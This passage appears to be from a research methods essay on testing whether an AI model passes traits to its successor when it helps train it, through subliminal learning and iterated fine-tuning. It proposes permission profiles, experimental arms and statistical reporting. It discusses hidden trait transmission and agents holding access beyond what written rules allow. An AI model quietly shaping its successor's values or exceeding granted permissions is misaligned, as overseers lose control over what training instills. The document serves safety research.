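A predecessor can also have a strong preference but transmit it poorly. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on synthetic documents. When they put the statements about bears at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but they passed on much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teachers' own preference and weakened the transfer. So experimenters can't establish that a predecessor is suitable just by measuring its trait, because how they instilled the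 trait also affects how well it passes on.

The experiment's weak point may instead be the successor. The *AgentHabit* researchers chose Gemma 4 12B because it was the only model in their evaluation that they had enough computing power to fine-tune. Many outside experimenters will face similar limits. But Tang and colleagues found that the amount transmitted between two models could change greatly when the models swapped the roles of teacher and student. A null result with a small successor from another family is therefore weak evidence about a company whose successor starts from the same pretrained model as its predecessor. Larger successors might also pick up more, though it isn't clear that they always would.

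Effects can also build up over generations if each model becomes the starting point for the next, as in the earlier example of a biased grader. They don't build up this way if the company returns to the original model each time. The change in the first generation may be too small to notice. A grader that multiplied the odds of a trait by 1.2 in each generation would raise it from 12% to only about 14% after one generation, but to 46% after ten.

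Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar difference. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. When every generation restarted from the original model, ordinary fine-tuning mostly left the traits steady or weakened them. A trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials with synthetic documents. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one fine-tuning experiment on chat replies, optimism grew if 24 examples had first instilled it, but nearly vanished if 26 had.

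The outcome was different for preference training, in which a model learns to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Roe and colleagues treated the newest model's answers as the preferred ones. Traits grew reliably when each generation continued from the previous one, but mostly didn't when each restarted from the original model. Real users wouldn't always prefer the newest model, so this set-up probably exaggerates the growth. Still, an experimenter who reports a null result after one generation should say whether that result is meant to apply to a company that keeps training the same model.

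### A delegation profile for mid-2026

The premise that outsiders can know a company's practice is the weakest of the three. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep "AI permission lists" of the actions their AI systems may take and the human review each one requires. They think this is fairly feasible, because companies using research agents already have to make these decisions. IFP, an American policy think tank, recommends that companies publicly share information about the automation of AI research and that Congress legislate for transparency. For now, an experimenter has to assemble a profile from scattered statements.

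A rule from Epoch AI is useful for deciding how detailed the profile should be. In their task list, its researchers split a task if AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. By this rule, "prepare the training data" needs several rows, because a company could let agents write responses long before it let them set the data mixture.

In the table below, "documented" means a company has reported the practice in its own work, "inferred" means published facts make it likely, and "unknown" means the public evidence is inconclusive. For each entry, the last column gives the matching permission for an experiment.

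| Step | Who does it | Basis | What the predecessor may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the successor should value | Person | Documented for Anthropic | Nothing |
| Choose the research question | Person | Documented for Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing |
| Choose prompts for the training data | Unclear | Unknown | Nothing; people supply the prompts |
| Write responses | Agent | Documented for Anthropic | Write them; a person reads a sample |
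| Filter responses | Agent, with a person's check | Inferred | Write the filter; a person approves it |
| Set the data mixture | Unclear | Unknown | Nothing; a person sets it |
| Write the rubric | Person | Inferred | Nothing |
| Apply the rubric | Agent | Documented for Anthropic | Score the successor's answers |
| Edit training code | Agent, with a person's check | Inferred | Propose patches; a person approves them |
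| Start small experiments | Agent | Documented for one Anthropic project | Start runs within a fixed budget |
| Start the main training run | Person | Documented for OpenAI | Nothing |
| Monitor the main run | Agent | Inferred | Read the logs and alert a person |
| Choose which checkpoint goes forward | Unclear | Unknown | Report test scores; a person chooses |
| Approve release | Person | Documented for OpenAI | Nothing |

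This table is a composite because neither company has published enough to fill every row. Researchers who want to advise one company should use that company's own entries wherever they can.

The three unknown steps all involve selection, and in the table a person makes each of those choices. This avoids assuming more delegation than the evidence shows, but if agents already set the data mixture at some companies, an experiment based on the table will probably underestimate transmission there.

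The amount of human checking is uncertain even where the division of work is documented. Chan and colleagues warn that a company may easily grant exceptions to its written rules, or that people may approve work with little scrutiny. An experimenter therefore has to choose a level of checking and state it. For instance, a reviewer might read 50 of the 10,000 responses and have ten minutes for each patch. If the budget allows, it would be worth repeating the experiment with a reviewer who reads 1,000 responses, since a company could change the amount of checking more easily than the settings in most other rows.

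### Three sets of permissions

A single experiment can combine the benefits of a realistic test and an upper-bound test by training successors under three sets of permissions, or arms:

- In the full-data arm, the predecessor chooses the prompts and writes every response, and nobody edits them.
- In the matched arm, the predecessor has the permissions in the table.
- In the extended arm, the predecessor has the permissions in the table and also writes the rubric and sets the data mixture.

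Suppose a predecessor has a harmless habit of using gardening to explain things. When asked to illustrate an idea with an example of its choice, it picks a gardening example 90% of the time. The experimenter also prepares a control predecessor from the same model, using equally long documents that don't mention gardening. Tang and colleagues used this kind of control in their distillation experiments and called it a placebo teacher.

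Each arm needs its own control successors, because the arm's procedure might change how often a successor mentions gardening. For example, a model that writes all the data might use more homely examples than people would, whether or not it favors gardening examples itself. For simplicity, suppose the control successors use gardening examples 12% of the time in every arm, which is 78 percentage points less often than the predecessor.

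| Arm | Successors' use of gardening examples | Transmission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 70% | (70 − 12) / 78 = 0.74 |
| Matched | 20% | (20 − 12) / 78 = 0.10 |
| Extended | 45% | (45 − 12) / 78 = 0.42 |

The same predecessor passed on most of its habit when it wrote all the data, so the low matched rate can't simply mean that this predecessor can't transmit the habit or that this successor can't acquire it. The difference between 0.74 and 0.10 must come largely from the permissions. If the full-data rate had also been near zero, the experimenter would have learned very little from the matched result.

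The extended result shows what a company might risk by delegating a little more. It is also useful if the profile is wrong, which is possible because the evidence that people write the rubric is indirect and nobody outside the companies knows who sets the mixture. If agents already write the rubric and set the mixture, 0.42 is a better estimate for the company than 0.10.

The extended arm changes two permissions at once, so the rise from 0.10 to 0.42 could come mostly from either. Two further arms, one granting only the rubric permission and one only the mixture permission, would separate their effects. The mixture arm may deserve priority because Hao and Ho's models usually raised the share of data that matched their own self-conception when a question gave them the choice. This arm would test whether a model also does so as part of a real job, and whether that changes the successor.

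### Training runs, not answers, are the sample

Suppose the experimenter trains five successors and five control successors in each arm and asks each one 1,000 questions. In the matched arm, each group then gives 5,000 answers. If the experimenter treated these answers as independent, the 8-point gap between 20% and 12% would have a standard error of about 0.7 points and would look like very strong evidence of a difference.

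The 1,000 answers from one successor aren't independent, because they all depend on what happened in its training. That run might by chance have produced a successor unusually keen on gardening, and asking it more questions would only measure its keenness more precisely. The sample size is therefore the number of training runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses the same rule in its statistics, and counts checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

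If the results of separate runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the gap is

6 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 3.8 points.

The 8-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors. In a very large sample, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level is 1.96. With only ten runs, the estimate of the spread is itself uncertain, which raises the threshold to about 2.3, so the gap is not significant at that level (p ≈ 0.07). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, or roughly −0.01 to 0.21 as a transmission rate. The experimenter can't rule out that nothing passed to the successor, or that the transmission rate was about a fifth.

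With about ten successors and ten controls, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points. The other arms need fewer runs because their gaps are larger, at 58 and 33 points. If the experimenter expected this pattern and had 30 runs available, 16 could go to the matched arm, eight to the extended arm and six to the full-data arm. The standard error in the matched arm would fall to 3 points, making an 8-point gap significant. The experimenter should fix this split before seeing the results, to avoid adding runs only where a result was disappointing.

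The 6-point spread in the example is invented, but real spreads can be at least as large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, which differed only in their random seeds, varied in accuracy by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers had tested. One extra run overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended. Because some behaviours vary more than others, an experimenter should measure the spread of the trait under test in a few runs that differ only in their seeds before choosing the size of the experiment. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cautions that even five seeds may be too few for firm conclusions, though it tested a much older and smaller model.

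A fully separate run also has to repeat the predecessor's work. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that most of the variation between students came from the random seed used to generate the teacher's data, and little from the seed used in training. Suppose the 6-point spread combines a 5-point spread between datasets with a 3.3-point spread between training runs on the same dataset. If five successors each learn from a fresh dataset, their average has a standard error of 2.7 points. If all five learn from one dataset, the standard error is 5.2 points, because they share that dataset's chance peculiarities. The predecessor in the matched arm should therefore start again for each run, with new responses, scores and patches.

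Asking too few questions adds a different kind of error. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models with 20 random seeds each and found that their scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was worst on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. In the gardening example, asking 40 questions would add an error of about 6 points to each successor's result, as much as the spread between runs. Asking 1,000 would reduce this error to little more than 1 point.

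### What to report

A company can compare an experiment with its own practice only if the report describes the permissions actually used. The most important details are these:

| Detail | What to state |
|---|---|
| Starting models | The exact checkpoint from which the predecessor and the successor each began |
| Data share | How much of the successor's training data the predecessor wrote, at each stage |
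| Filters | Who wrote each filter, what it removed and how much |
| Human checks | How many examples, scores and patches a person read, and what the person rejected |
| Later training | Which stages followed the predecessor's work, with the trait measured after each |

The starting models matter partly because researchers still disagree about whether a trait can pass through unrelated data when teacher and student begin with different parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it cannot, while Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer in that case.

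Later training can change the conclusion entirely, as ordinary fine-tuning did in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment on compassion for animals. If the gardening experimenter measured the successors only before later training, a company that always does such training couldn't apply the result.

The report should also include training settings, because two laboratories that use different settings may wrongly attribute a difference in their results to the permissions. When *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* varied the number of parameters that LoRA could adjust, the share of answers that mentioned eagles ranged from about 7% to 72%. The effect was generally strongest at intermediate sizes. However, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites later work in which this pattern disappeared once researchers tuned the learning rate for each size and used enough data.

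The experimenter should also report how they recognised the trait. Some students of wolf-loving teachers named the wolverine as their favourite animal, which a search for "wolf" doesn't count. In the gardening example, a search for "garden" would miss an explanation about pruning roses but count one about Madison Square Garden.

### When to revise the profile

A profile should carry a date, because some entries will soon be wrong. Any of these events should prompt a revision:

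- The company grants or withdraws a permission that affects what the successor learns.
- The company gives the work to a more capable model, or starts its successors from a different checkpoint.
- A new disclosure fills in an unknown entry or contradicts an inferred one.
- An incident reveals that agents had access that the written rules denied them.
- Agents begin a kind of work that has no row in the profile.

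The profile can easily miss new kinds of work because it starts from how people train models now. Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list based on human tasks would miss. Chan and colleagues add that many measures of automation record only changes that have already happened. An experimenter should therefore ask companies which permissions they expect to grant next, and use the answers to choose the extended arm.

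A revised profile doesn't always require a new experiment. If the company in the gardening example let its agents write rubrics and set the data mixture, the extended arm would already provide an estimate. If it instead allowed them to restart the main training run from an earlier checkpoint, none of the three arms would cover the change, so the experimenter would need to test it separately.
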